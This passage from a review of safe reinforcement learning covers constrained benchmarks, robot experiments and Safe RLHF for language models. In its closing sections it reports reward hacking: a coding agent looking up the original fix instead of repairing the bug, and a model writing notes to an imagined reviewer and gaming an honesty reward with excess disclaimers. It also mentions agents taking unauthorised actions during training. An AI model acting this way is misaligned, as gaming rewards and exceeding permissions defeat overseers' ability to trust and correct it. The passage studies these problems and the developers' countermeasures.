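Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. PPO has a setting called the *clip*, which limits how far one update can change the policy. CRAX used a clip of 0.3, from defaults that another group had tuned for unconstrained walking and running. Tomilin and colleagues then tried a clip of 0.1 on Push at level 1, in shorter runs with three seeds:

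| Method | Reward, clip of 0.3 | Reward, clip of 0.1 | Cost, clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which does not use the clip, earned 50.3 in the same tests. It ranked first on this task in the main comparison, but changing one setting unrelated to safety puts PPO-Lag well ahead. PPO-Lag's low rewards in CRAX may therefore be due as much to its default settings as to the Lagrangian method.

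Costs were less sensitive. PPO-Lag, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Goal and Push with nearly every setting tested. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns, however, that too large a starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and too small a value can lead to violations. Both accounts may be right, because CRAX's longer runs give λ far more time to settle, while a poor choice matters more in a run of 10 million steps.

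Sauté's results are extremely sensitive to the benchmark and to one setting, the discount on its safety budget. In *Saute RL*, its developers tested it on a Car task, where its cost averaged only 0.22 during training and it earned almost as much reward as TRPO-Lag. In CRAX, it was safe on a quarter of the tasks. On Goal, it had a high cost with a discount of 0.99 (reward 34.6, cost 93.6) and failed to earn a positive reward with 0.999 (reward −0.6, cost 0.2).

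The underlying learning algorithm also affects the rankings. Tomilin and colleagues built a Lagrangian version of SAC, which learns from stored experience, and compared it with PPO-Lag on four tasks. The two performed similarly overall, but the SAC version scored 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, against 2,719 for PPO-Lag. PPO-Lag did better on Goal and the speed-limited Ant.

### Safety during training, and learning from images

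The ranking changes again if unsafe steps during training count. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training for PPO-Lag, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS on the level 1 tasks. P3O, the method with the most wins, learned fastest on average but also violated the limit most on every task except Circle, so its wins are a poor guide to safe exploration. On the speed-limited humanoid, its average overshoot during training was larger than the whole budget. The PID version had fewer violations than PPO-Lag on every task where either had any, although its final policies exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lag's did.

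All these results come from agents that receive distances and joint positions as numbers. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on small colour images, taken from the robot's viewpoint or from outside it. On five of the eight level 1 tasks, no method learned a useful policy, not even unconstrained PPO. On the other three, Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward than with numerical readings, and the constrained methods no longer reliably stayed within the limit. Outside views gave worse results than the robot's own.

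### Do model-based agents do better?

CRAX did not include any model-based agents, which plan or practise with a learned model of their environment. These agents could in principle explore more safely, because mistakes made inside the learned model cause no harm.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines a learned model of the environment, called a *world model*, with Lagrangian methods. One version plans its actions by simulating their rewards and costs in the model, and weighs the two with a PID-controlled multiplier. Another trains a policy on experience generated by the model, using an *augmented* Lagrangian, which keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty term.

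A model can also be wrong, and an agent that trusts it may plan an unsafe action. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with several models that all fit the data so far. For each episode, their method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi,\bar f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\;\text{ for every model } m,\qquad J_s(\pi,\bar f)\ge \kappa$$

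Here f̄ is the average model, f^m is one of the sampled models and Δ is a safety margin. J_s measures how uncertain the models are about the states the policy would visit, and κ is the lower limit on that uncertainty. The first constraint makes the agent cautious, and the second makes it gather information.

Suppose five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 for a policy, with a limit of 25 and no margin. An agent using the average prediction, 19.6, would accept the policy. This method rejects it because one plausible model predicts a violation. As the agent collects data, the models' predictions converge and more policies become acceptable.

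Vignola and colleagues prove that if the models are Gaussian processes, there is a high probability that the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires a known bound on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe under every plausible model. For complex robots, they use five neural networks instead, which the proof does not cover.

In 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, including a navigation task and a car task from Safety Gym, the neural version stayed within the limit in every training episode and earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with. A version that used only the average prediction was less reliable. The neural version's training record is much better than PPO-Lag's, but it excludes any unsafe steps taken to collect the stored dataset that each agent first learned from.

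*ActSafe*, a 2025 method from the same line of research, also plans for uncertainty in its model. It spends its first episodes only exploring, then pursues reward. On a pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues' method reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five exploratory episodes, because it could pursue reward from the start. The pendulum task has no obstacles or changing layouts, so this result is weak evidence about which method would do better on PointGoal1.

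### Have other methods overtaken Lagrangian ones?

In CRAX, P3O and FOCOPS have overtaken PPO-Lag on reward within the limit, at least with the default settings, but PPO-Lag is still the most reliable at the end of training. Model-based agents have the most promising results for safety during training, but Vignola and colleagues did not test PPO-Lag or TRPO-Lag. They also report the Safety Gym results as learning curves, so there is no common table for ranking model-based and model-free agents.

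Lagrangian methods also remain the standard starting point. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) calls them dominant among model-free methods. Much of the recent progress on the original tasks consists of better multipliers, such as the state-dependent one by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs than earlier Lagrangian methods.

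The 2019 baselines are no longer the best in every respect, but most of the methods that have improved on them still use PPO-Lag's central idea, an adjustable penalty on cost. P3O adjusts a penalty weight in response to violations, SafeDreamer uses multipliers inside its planner, and Vignola and colleagues enforce their constraints on complex robots with an augmented Lagrangian.

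## Have these methods been used on real robots?

Researchers have used both constrained training and safety filters on real robots, mostly in laboratory experiments and often after training in simulation. "Used on a robot" can describe quite different situations:

- *Before deployment.* A policy learns under constraints in a simulator and then runs on a robot.
- *During learning on hardware.* The robot itself learns by trial and error while an algorithm enforces a constraint.
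- *After deployment.* A filter guards a controller that has finished learning.
- *In routine use.* A company relies on the method in its products or factories.

Only learning on hardware is safe exploration in the original sense, because mistakes in a simulator harm nobody.

### Walking robots with eleven constraints

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for seven simulated robots and ran them on two real ones, the four-legged Raibo and Mini-cheetah. They mainly wanted to reduce engineering work. Earlier walking controllers used 6 to 14 reward terms, for things like speed, posture and foot height, and engineers had to balance them by trial and error, often for months.

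Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms: following a commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. Six of these limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the robot's trunk touching the ground. The other five limit the average of a quantity, such as how fast the feet slip.

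The algorithm was not a Lagrangian method. Kim and colleagues considered those too sensitive to settings such as the multiplier's starting value, and often unstable in training. They modified *interior-point policy optimization* and combined it with TRPO. The algorithm maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{k}\log\big(d_k-J_k(\pi)\big)$$

where J_k is the cost for constraint k, d_k is its limit and t is a fixed setting. The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit, which acts like a penalty weight of 1/(t(d_k − J_k)). With t at 100, the weight is 1 when the cost is 0.01 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.001 below. The weight depends only on the present distance from the limit, so it doesn't build up over time like a Lagrange multiplier.

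The logarithm is undefined once a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained policy may exceed several limits. When a cost is over its real limit, the algorithm therefore sets a temporary limit just above the current cost. For example, if the real limit is 0.025 and the policy's cost is 0.1, the temporary limit is 0.1005. The algorithm lowers the temporary limit as the policy improves.

This would be a poor way to explore safely on a physical robot, because the algorithm tolerates any violation at the start. Kim and colleagues trained in simulation, where they say safe exploration "is not important", so they did not need to avoid early violations.

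The controller was trained for use on a real robot in two stages. A *teacher* policy first learned with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction of the ground. A *student* policy then learned to imitate it using only the robot's own sensors. The simulator also varied friction, delays and sensor noise so the controller would tolerate differences between the simulator and the robot.

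The controllers worked on the real robots without further training. Both robots walked steadily over difficult ground, including slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. Raibo climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second, roughly twice as fast as in earlier work.

Kim and colleagues also recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo to check the three constraints that its sensors could measure directly. The cost in the table is the average share of joints outside their permitted range.

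| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs were well within the limit, which is good evidence that these constraints carried over to the robot, but the limits applied to averages. Raibo has 12 controlled joints and its controller acts 100 times a second, so a cost of 0.007 over 25 minutes corresponds to about 12,600 joint readings outside the permitted range. The outdoor check also left out contact between the robot's body and the ground, which matters more for preventing damage.

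P3O, one of the methods that won most often in CRAX, ended with a joint-angle cost in simulation exactly at the limit of 0.025. A policy scores higher on a benchmark if it uses its whole cost budget to earn more reward. On a real robot, a policy at the limit has no margin for errors in the simulator.

### Learning to stand up without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, did use a Lagrangian method, and they removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels. It had to stand up from many different starting poses. With the reward set to zero, the policy maximises

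$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where γ is a discount on later steps and g_m measures how well the robot satisfies constraint m. The multipliers λ_m adjust themselves during training, so they replace the reward weights that an engineer would otherwise have to choose.

The constraints required the legs to end in the right position and the body to end level. They also prohibited falling, touching the floor with the body, and rotating a hip joint faster than 2 radians per second. In simulation, adding the hip constraint cut the highest hip speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second. With all the constraints in place, it was 1.7, still within the limit. The robot's body occasionally touched the floor despite the constraint against it.

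Ishihara and colleagues trained the policy in MuJoCo and ran it on the real robot without further training. They tried 19 starting poses, including nine difficult ones with extended legs, and the robot stood up every time. They did not report how often the real robot broke a constraint while standing up.

PPO-Lag was the most reliable method in CRAX at staying within the cost limit, but it failed to learn this task even in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues succeeded with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic that predicts the whole distribution of future returns. PPO-Lag also failed on a simulated pendulum when the constraint applied only at the last step of an episode. Safety Gym's costs can arise at any step, so success there is weak evidence that a method can handle constraints that apply only at the end.

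### Were the constraints for safety?

Both projects used constraints mainly to replace reward tuning. Kim and colleagues say this explicitly and contrast their work with studies that used constraints for safety. They also changed constraints to make a robot bound instead of trot, or crawl under an obstacle. Although a required gait is a matter of style, limits on torque and hip speed can protect the machine and people nearby.

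The results nevertheless support part of Safety Gym's case for constraints. Ray and colleagues argued that a designer knows what outcome is acceptable but can't calculate the penalty weight that will produce it. Kim and colleagues found that constraints avoid this problem in practice. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 centimetres can write that number into a constraint, and can copy motor limits from the robot's specifications.

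Ray and colleagues also conjectured that safety requirements would transfer easily between tasks. Kim and colleagues tested a similar kind of transfer, between robots rather than tasks. They retuned only one reward weight across seven robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. They also adjusted some constraints to each robot's size and shape, but those adjustments had a clear physical meaning.

### From Safety-Gymnasium to household robots

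The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe has also worked on robots that follow instructions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a Lagrangian method to a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The team included Jiaming Ji, the lead author of both earlier projects.

The robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both. It incurred costs for getting stuck in corners, hitting things it had seen but could no longer see, disturbing fragile or precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove. The comparison model, FLaRe, was trained with reinforcement learning without safety constraints.

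| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% | 82.2% | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% | 91.2% | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Find it and pick it up | 63.7% | 60.5% | 8.1 | 43.4 |

SafeVLA reduced the total cost by 84% without lowering the success rate, whereas Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym usually lost much of their reward. One likely reason for the difference is that Safety Gym's agents learned from scratch, while SafeVLA fine-tuned an existing model.

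These results and the demonstrations on the *SafeVLA* project page all come from AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. They show that the method can work with large robot models, but not that it keeps a physical robot safe.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that this approach, Lagrangian fine-tuning, often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Their method pursues reward where a learned critic predicts that the robot can remain safe, and focuses on recovery near unsafe states. Compared with SafeVLA, it reduced safety costs by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13 across five benchmarks.

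*VLSA* (2025) objects instead that retraining a large model is expensive and that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty rather than a strict rule. It proposes a constraint layer that works with an existing model without retraining.

### Robots that learned on hardware

Vignola and colleagues tested their model-based method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The car learned from its own driving, and its controller acted 60 times a second. Delays in the motors and position measurements made the task harder.

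The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so, unlike in Safety Gym, a hard crash counted for more than a scrape. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used only the average of its neural networks' predictions, instead of applying the limit to each network's prediction, had higher costs during training. The experiment directly demonstrated safe exploration on a physical machine, but three runs with one small car are too few to show how often the method would fail.

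The algorithm had already trained on recordings of real driving before it began learning online. Vignola and colleagues explain that some prior knowledge is necessary, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the machine behaves. The method also assumes that each episode starts afresh, which in effect requires someone to reset the car. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice.

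Cao and colleagues took a different approach with a physical cart-pole, using AutoSafe, their method for blending the agent's action with a safe one. The safe action came from a simple controller that they designed beforehand from a model of the system. They measured the safety margin as

$$\Delta(s)=1-s^{\top}Ps$$

where s contains the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, measured from the balanced state, and P is a matrix calculated from the model. The margin is 1 at the balanced state and zero on the boundary of the region where the simple controller can keep the system safe.

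The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer, and acted 50 times a second while a separate workstation updated it. In three runs, the system remained safe while its performance improved. The weight on the safe controller fell over time, which gave the learned policy more control.

The simulated comparison by Cao and colleagues suggests why they did not rely on a Lagrangian method for the physical system. The table shows the average number of safety violations over five runs. The switching filter switches to the safe controller whenever the margin gets too small.

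| Method | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 74 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian method | 99 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Switching filter | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favored the filter and AutoSafe because, unlike the Lagrangian method, they had a safe controller to fall back on. The Lagrangian method also earned almost no reward on the quadrotor and very little on the four-legged robot, so its very high violation counts may partly reflect failed training. Even so, the 99 violations on the cart-pole would be hard to accept on a physical machine.

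But Lagrangian methods have also been used on real robots. One algorithm that Ishihara and colleagues tested, a Lagrangian form of soft actor-critic, comes from Ha and colleagues' study of a legged robot, *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. Kim and colleagues also mention earlier robots that trained in the real world with an extra safe policy that could intervene.

These examples show how much protection a learning robot tends to need beyond its learning algorithm. The car had recorded data and resets, and the cart-pole had a reliable backup controller. Both were also small machines in controlled settings, where failure would do little damage.

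### Filters on finished controllers

Even a well-trained robot can make dangerous mistakes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a model trained on human demonstrations reproduces the behaviour in them but has no separate mechanism for enforcing safety.

In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) applied a learned filter to a UR3 robot arm. The arm had learned from demonstrations to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. Spilling almonds outside the pan or hitting something counted as a failure.

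The filter is based on how the probability of staying safe declines over time. For a long run of t steps from state s, this probability is approximately

$$P(\text{safe for } t \text{ steps})\approx C\,\varphi(s)\,\gamma^{t}$$

where C is a constant, φ(s) measures the relative safety of the starting state and γ measures the safety of the whole policy. Small differences in γ matter over long runs. After 1,000 steps, γᵗ is about 0.90 if γ is 0.9999 but only 0.37 if γ is 0.999.

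A neural network learned a similar score for each combination of state and action. At every step, the policy proposed 50 actions, and the filter scored them and picked the tenth safest. It skipped the top nine because the highest scores could belong to unusual actions for which the network had little data.

With this setting, the arm was safer than with either the unfiltered policy or a policy trained only on successful demonstrations. The score also dropped when the arm had a poor grip on the bowl, before any almonds spilled. Jang and colleagues ran only 20 trials per setting, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

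The filter also had to learn from failures, so its data included 203 attempts that ended in a spill or collision, along with 150 successful ones. Spilling almonds to collect training data is acceptable, but injuring people would not be. Jang and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could supply common-sense safety rules and reduce the need for examples of failure.

Tachyon 3, which used Lagrangian training to learn to stand up, has also used a motion controller based on control barrier functions. Takasugi and Kinoshita, two of the engineers behind *Constraints as Rewards*, presented the controller with other colleagues in 2024.

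### Did the benchmarks produce these methods?

The filters come from control engineering. The backup controller in AutoSafe follows *Simplex*, a design that Lui Sha published in 2001, 18 years before Safety Gym. Sha also co-wrote the AutoSafe paper. Jang and colleagues present their filter as an alternative to control barrier functions and reachability analysis, both established tools of control theory. Brunke and colleagues write that control researchers have long studied how to make safe decisions under uncertainty.

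The constrained training methods draw more on reinforcement learning research. Kim and colleagues adapted an existing constrained algorithm and used public implementations of such algorithms, while Ishihara and colleagues took PPO-Lag from the Safety Gym paper. Both groups had to change the methods considerably. Kim and colleagues note that earlier algorithms had been tested on simulated tasks with only one or two constraints, far fewer than a walking robot needs.

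The benchmarks contributed to this work most clearly as a place to test methods. Vignola and colleagues tested theirs on Safety Gym tasks as well as the race car, and Cao and colleagues used a quadrotor task from the team behind safe-control-gym. Ji and colleagues likewise presented Safety-Gymnasium as a way to evaluate and compare safety performance, which they hoped would lead to safer real-world applications.

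### Is any of this routine in industry?

None of these experiments is evidence of routine industrial use. Large companies have shown an interest, since Sony employees developed the method for Tachyon 3 and Samsung funded the work on legged robots. But success in research doesn't show that a robot can work as a product for years among customers or factory staff.

In 2021, Brunke and colleagues called control "the bedrock of all current robot applications" and described the transfer of learned policies to real systems as a research area in itself. That assessment is five years old and does not show whether companies now use constrained training.

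Published experiments are a particularly poor guide to how industry uses filters, because a manufacturer could fit a backup controller as ordinary safety engineering without calling it safe reinforcement learning or publishing the details. Evidence from robot makers, safety certifiers and accident investigations would be more informative than another laboratory result.

### Did training move into the real world?

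The robot studies from 2023 to 2026 mostly suggest that training still relies on simulation, although Ray and colleagues expected the limits of simulators to push it into the real world. Kim and colleagues described training in simulation and then transferring to hardware as the recent trend for legged robots. Ishihara and colleagues did the same in 2025, and SafeVLA drew on a collection of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. In 2026, Vignola and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning was still largely limited to settings with accurate simulators or good demonstration data.

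These studies are not a representative survey of robotics, but the amount of experience that training requires helps explain the pattern. Kim and colleagues trained for 1.6 billion time steps, which would take one robot about 185 days of continuous walking at 100 time steps a second. In simulation, training the teacher policy took about 24 hours on a desktop computer.

Simulators also became more useful than forecast. Varying friction, delays and noise during training lets a policy tolerate differences between the simulator and reality. Researchers can also learn a simulator from data. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models inside a *video world model*, which predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. It estimates progress and collision risk from these predictions and constrains the predicted costs.

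Learning from demonstrations is another way to avoid trial and error on hardware. Vision-language-action models usually start by imitating recorded behaviour, so they can learn basic skills without random exploration. Accidents can still happen during recording, as the failed almond-pouring attempts show.

Safe exploration may still be important even though the forecast has failed so far. Vignola and colleagues name safety and the amount of data required as the two main barriers to training on hardware. Training may have stayed in simulators partly because nobody had a dependable way to make real-world exploration safe.

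How much each barrier matters depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' 185 days of walking would be impractical even if every step were safe. Tachyon 3's policy needed about a million steps at 10 steps a second, or roughly 28 hours. A physical robot could run for that long, so damage from repeated falls would be a bigger obstacle than time.

Ray and colleagues made their prediction most strongly for very complex systems and for tasks centred on interaction with people. None of the robots described here learned by trial and error among people, so these experiments do not test the part of the prediction about human interaction.

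The most plausible use of safe exploration on robots may be to improve a policy that has already been trained mostly in simulation. Under Vignola and colleagues' theory, a simulator can supply the initial model if engineers can limit how far it differs from the real robot. The robot can then start cautiously and improve as it collects real data.

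## Have these methods reached large language models?

Researchers have applied Lagrangian methods to large language models with few changes. But developers mostly describe using other measures in their own training, such as repairing faulty training tasks and blocking dangerous actions. Safe exploration has become a practical problem again because some language-model agents have taken unauthorised actions on real computers during training.

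A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often tune it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then use PPO to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

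### From PPO-Lag to Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a single score has to reflect both how helpful a response is and how harmful. The two can conflict, since a model that refuses every difficult question is safe but useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave each quality its own score and used PPO-Lag to balance them. They belonged to the Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe. Their method has four steps:

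1. Crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The crowdworkers then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
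3. The researchers set a limit on the average cost.
4. PPO trains the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises while the average cost is over the limit.

If a user asks for help with a crime, the crowdworkers can rate a detailed plan as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, without having to decide which quality matters more.

For a pair of responses in which y₁ is the more harmful, the cost model C learns by minimising

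$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

Here, s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. A cost of 2 means an estimated 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

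Each part of the method has a counterpart in Safety Gym:

| Part of the CMDP | Safety Gym | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Sensor readings | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token |
| Episode | 1,000 steps | One response |
| Reward | Progress towards a goal | The reward model's score for the whole response |
| Cost | 1 for each unsafe step | The cost model's score for the whole response |
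| Cost limit | 25 | 0 in the first round of training, then −3 |

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they settled for limiting the average cost, as Safety Gym does.

The compromise is looser here because costs can be negative. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, which meets the stricter limit. Yet the cost model gives the tenth response a 99.8% chance of being harmful. In Safety Gym, a safe step costs 0 and cannot offset an unsafe one.

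The limit is also harder to interpret than one of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A designer has to find out by experiment how many harmful responses an average cost of −3 allows, which is much like searching for a penalty weight.

### The cost is now an estimate

A cost model can be wrong, unlike Safety Gym's cost function. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but its accuracy fell to 84.5% in the second round and was 85.9% in the third. PPO trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward and a low cost, and some of those could be harmful responses that the cost model scores too low.

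The labels are uncertain too. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% of the time on helpfulness. Agreement was lower, at 61.7%, when they gave a single overall preference, which supports asking about safety and helpfulness separately.

Safe RLHF supports Ray and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could learn a cost function from human data, and it removes the need to write a rule for every kind of harm. But the result depends on the crowdworkers' judgments and on how well the cost model generalises from them, so critics were partly right that constraints only move the alignment problem.

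### How well did it work?

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. They trained it in three rounds, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models each time. From the second round, they also tested the latest model with prompts designed to expose its weaknesses and added these prompts to the training set.

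The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, by 364 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means judges would prefer the final model about 89% of the time.

The multiplier explains only part of this drop. Alpaca-7B left a lot of room for improvement, and the attack prompts gave later rounds better training data. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks, though Dai and colleagues kept a tenth of the attack prompts for testing. Every conversation was a single question and answer.

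Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the responses less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

This is consistent with the Safety Gym argument that workable fixed weights are hard to find. Even with the multiplier, however, Dai and colleagues had to tune the method between rounds, changing the cost limit, the starting value of λ and how fast λ adjusts.

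Harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from an ordinary safety classifier instead of a cost model trained with rankings. The rankings show which of two harmful responses is worse, so they give PPO a direction for improvement that safe-or-unsafe labels alone do not.

### Safe RLHF's successors

The Peking University group applied the method to several datasets and kinds of model. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced an earlier set of safety labels, used PPO-Lag on Alpaca-7B and reported lower costs on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) used PPO-Lag with a later dataset. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text and kept the same rule for updating λ.

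*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors that changed the constraint. HC-RLHF, from 2025, replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee. RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can account for rare, very harmful responses that don't show up in an average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

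A third group changed how the penalty works:

- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each safety constraint its own multiplier. It aims to prove that the policy at the end of training is good, which an oscillating multiplier cannot ensure.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. In optimisation theory, a penalty that applies only above the limit can enforce a constraint exactly if its weight is large enough, but the designer usually does not know beforehand how large that is.

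Academic tests still often use small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the Peking University group's reward and cost models to train Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters. The reward and cost models were each about 100 times as large. Such a test can show that an algorithm works, but not how it would affect a leading commercial model.

### What do developers report using?

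Dai and colleagues contrasted their method with the training of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. They described Llama 2 as an example of training in which different models score different qualities and people adjust the weights on those scores by hand. By that account, Llama 2's training belongs with the fixed-penalty methods.

More recent accounts concentrate on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives an example from programming. The agent was supposed to repair a bug from its description, but it sometimes searched old discussions and code changes for the original repair. The developers responded in several ways:

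1. They wrote training examples based on such cases and used them before reinforcement learning began.
2. They removed later code changes from each task, along with leftover files that could reveal the solution.
3. They had a separate "hack agent" search the tasks for other ways to cheat. It found many that the developers had not seen in training.
4. They continued to check for cheating throughout training.

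*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had learned to write notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one, and had exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to rebuild its review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking and wrong settings, and repaired them before using them again.

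| Account | What the developers did | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Limited the average output of a cost model | Adaptive multiplier |
| Llama 2, as Dai and colleagues describe it | Combined separate scores | Weights adjusted by hand |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Added training examples, cleaned and checked tasks | Changes to data and tasks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Reviewed tasks, discarded bad training, blocked some actions | Changes to tasks, and classifiers |

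Most of these measures correct the reward instead of adding a separate cost. Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration and loopholes in the objective as different problems, and a cost limit is designed for safe exploration. A cost limit would also need a reliable cost signal, and the model that gamed a reward for honesty might have gamed a learned cost too.

Anthropic's post describes changes to training in some detail but mentions neither a cost limit nor a multiplier. This is only weak evidence that large developers don't use them, since companies rarely publish their full training methods.

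### Is the KL penalty the same idea?

RLHF usually includes another penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, the *reference model*. For each token, the training algorithm subtracts

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid\text{text so far})}$$

from the reward, where π is the probability that the current model gives to token a, and π_ref is the reference model's probability. Averaged over the model's own responses, the sum of these log ratios is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model has drifted. In Safe RLHF, β was 0.1. If training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the log ratio would be 0.69 and the penalty 0.069.

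The KL penalty is mathematically closely related to a cost constraint. A developer who wanted to keep the KL divergence below δ could maximise J_r − β(KL − δ) and raise β whenever the divergence exceeded δ. This would be a Lagrangian method with KL divergence in place of cost. Safe RLHF keeps β fixed, so its KL penalty is the kind of fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against.

Limiting drift does not necessarily limit harm. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts, so staying close to it would have preserved much of the harm. The KL penalty makes it harder for PPO to exploit errors in the reward model, but it preserves the reference model's good and bad behaviour equally. Dai and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the newly trained model after each round, so the penalty applied only to drift within a round, and the total drift could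 keep growing.

Safe RLHF uses both kinds of penalty at once, and treats them differently. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, then divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. For a single response, where KL stands for the sum of its log ratios, this gives

$$\frac{(R-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\text{KL})-\lambda\,(C+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\text{KL})}{1+\lambda}=\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}$$

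The weight on drift therefore stays at 0.05 for any λ. Increasing λ from 1 to 3 changes the weights on reward and cost relative to each other, lowering reward's share from a half to a quarter and raising cost's share from a half to three quarters.

The KL penalty also makes a shortcut possible. If the objective is R − λC − β KL, the best policy for a given λ has a known formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda\,C(y,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

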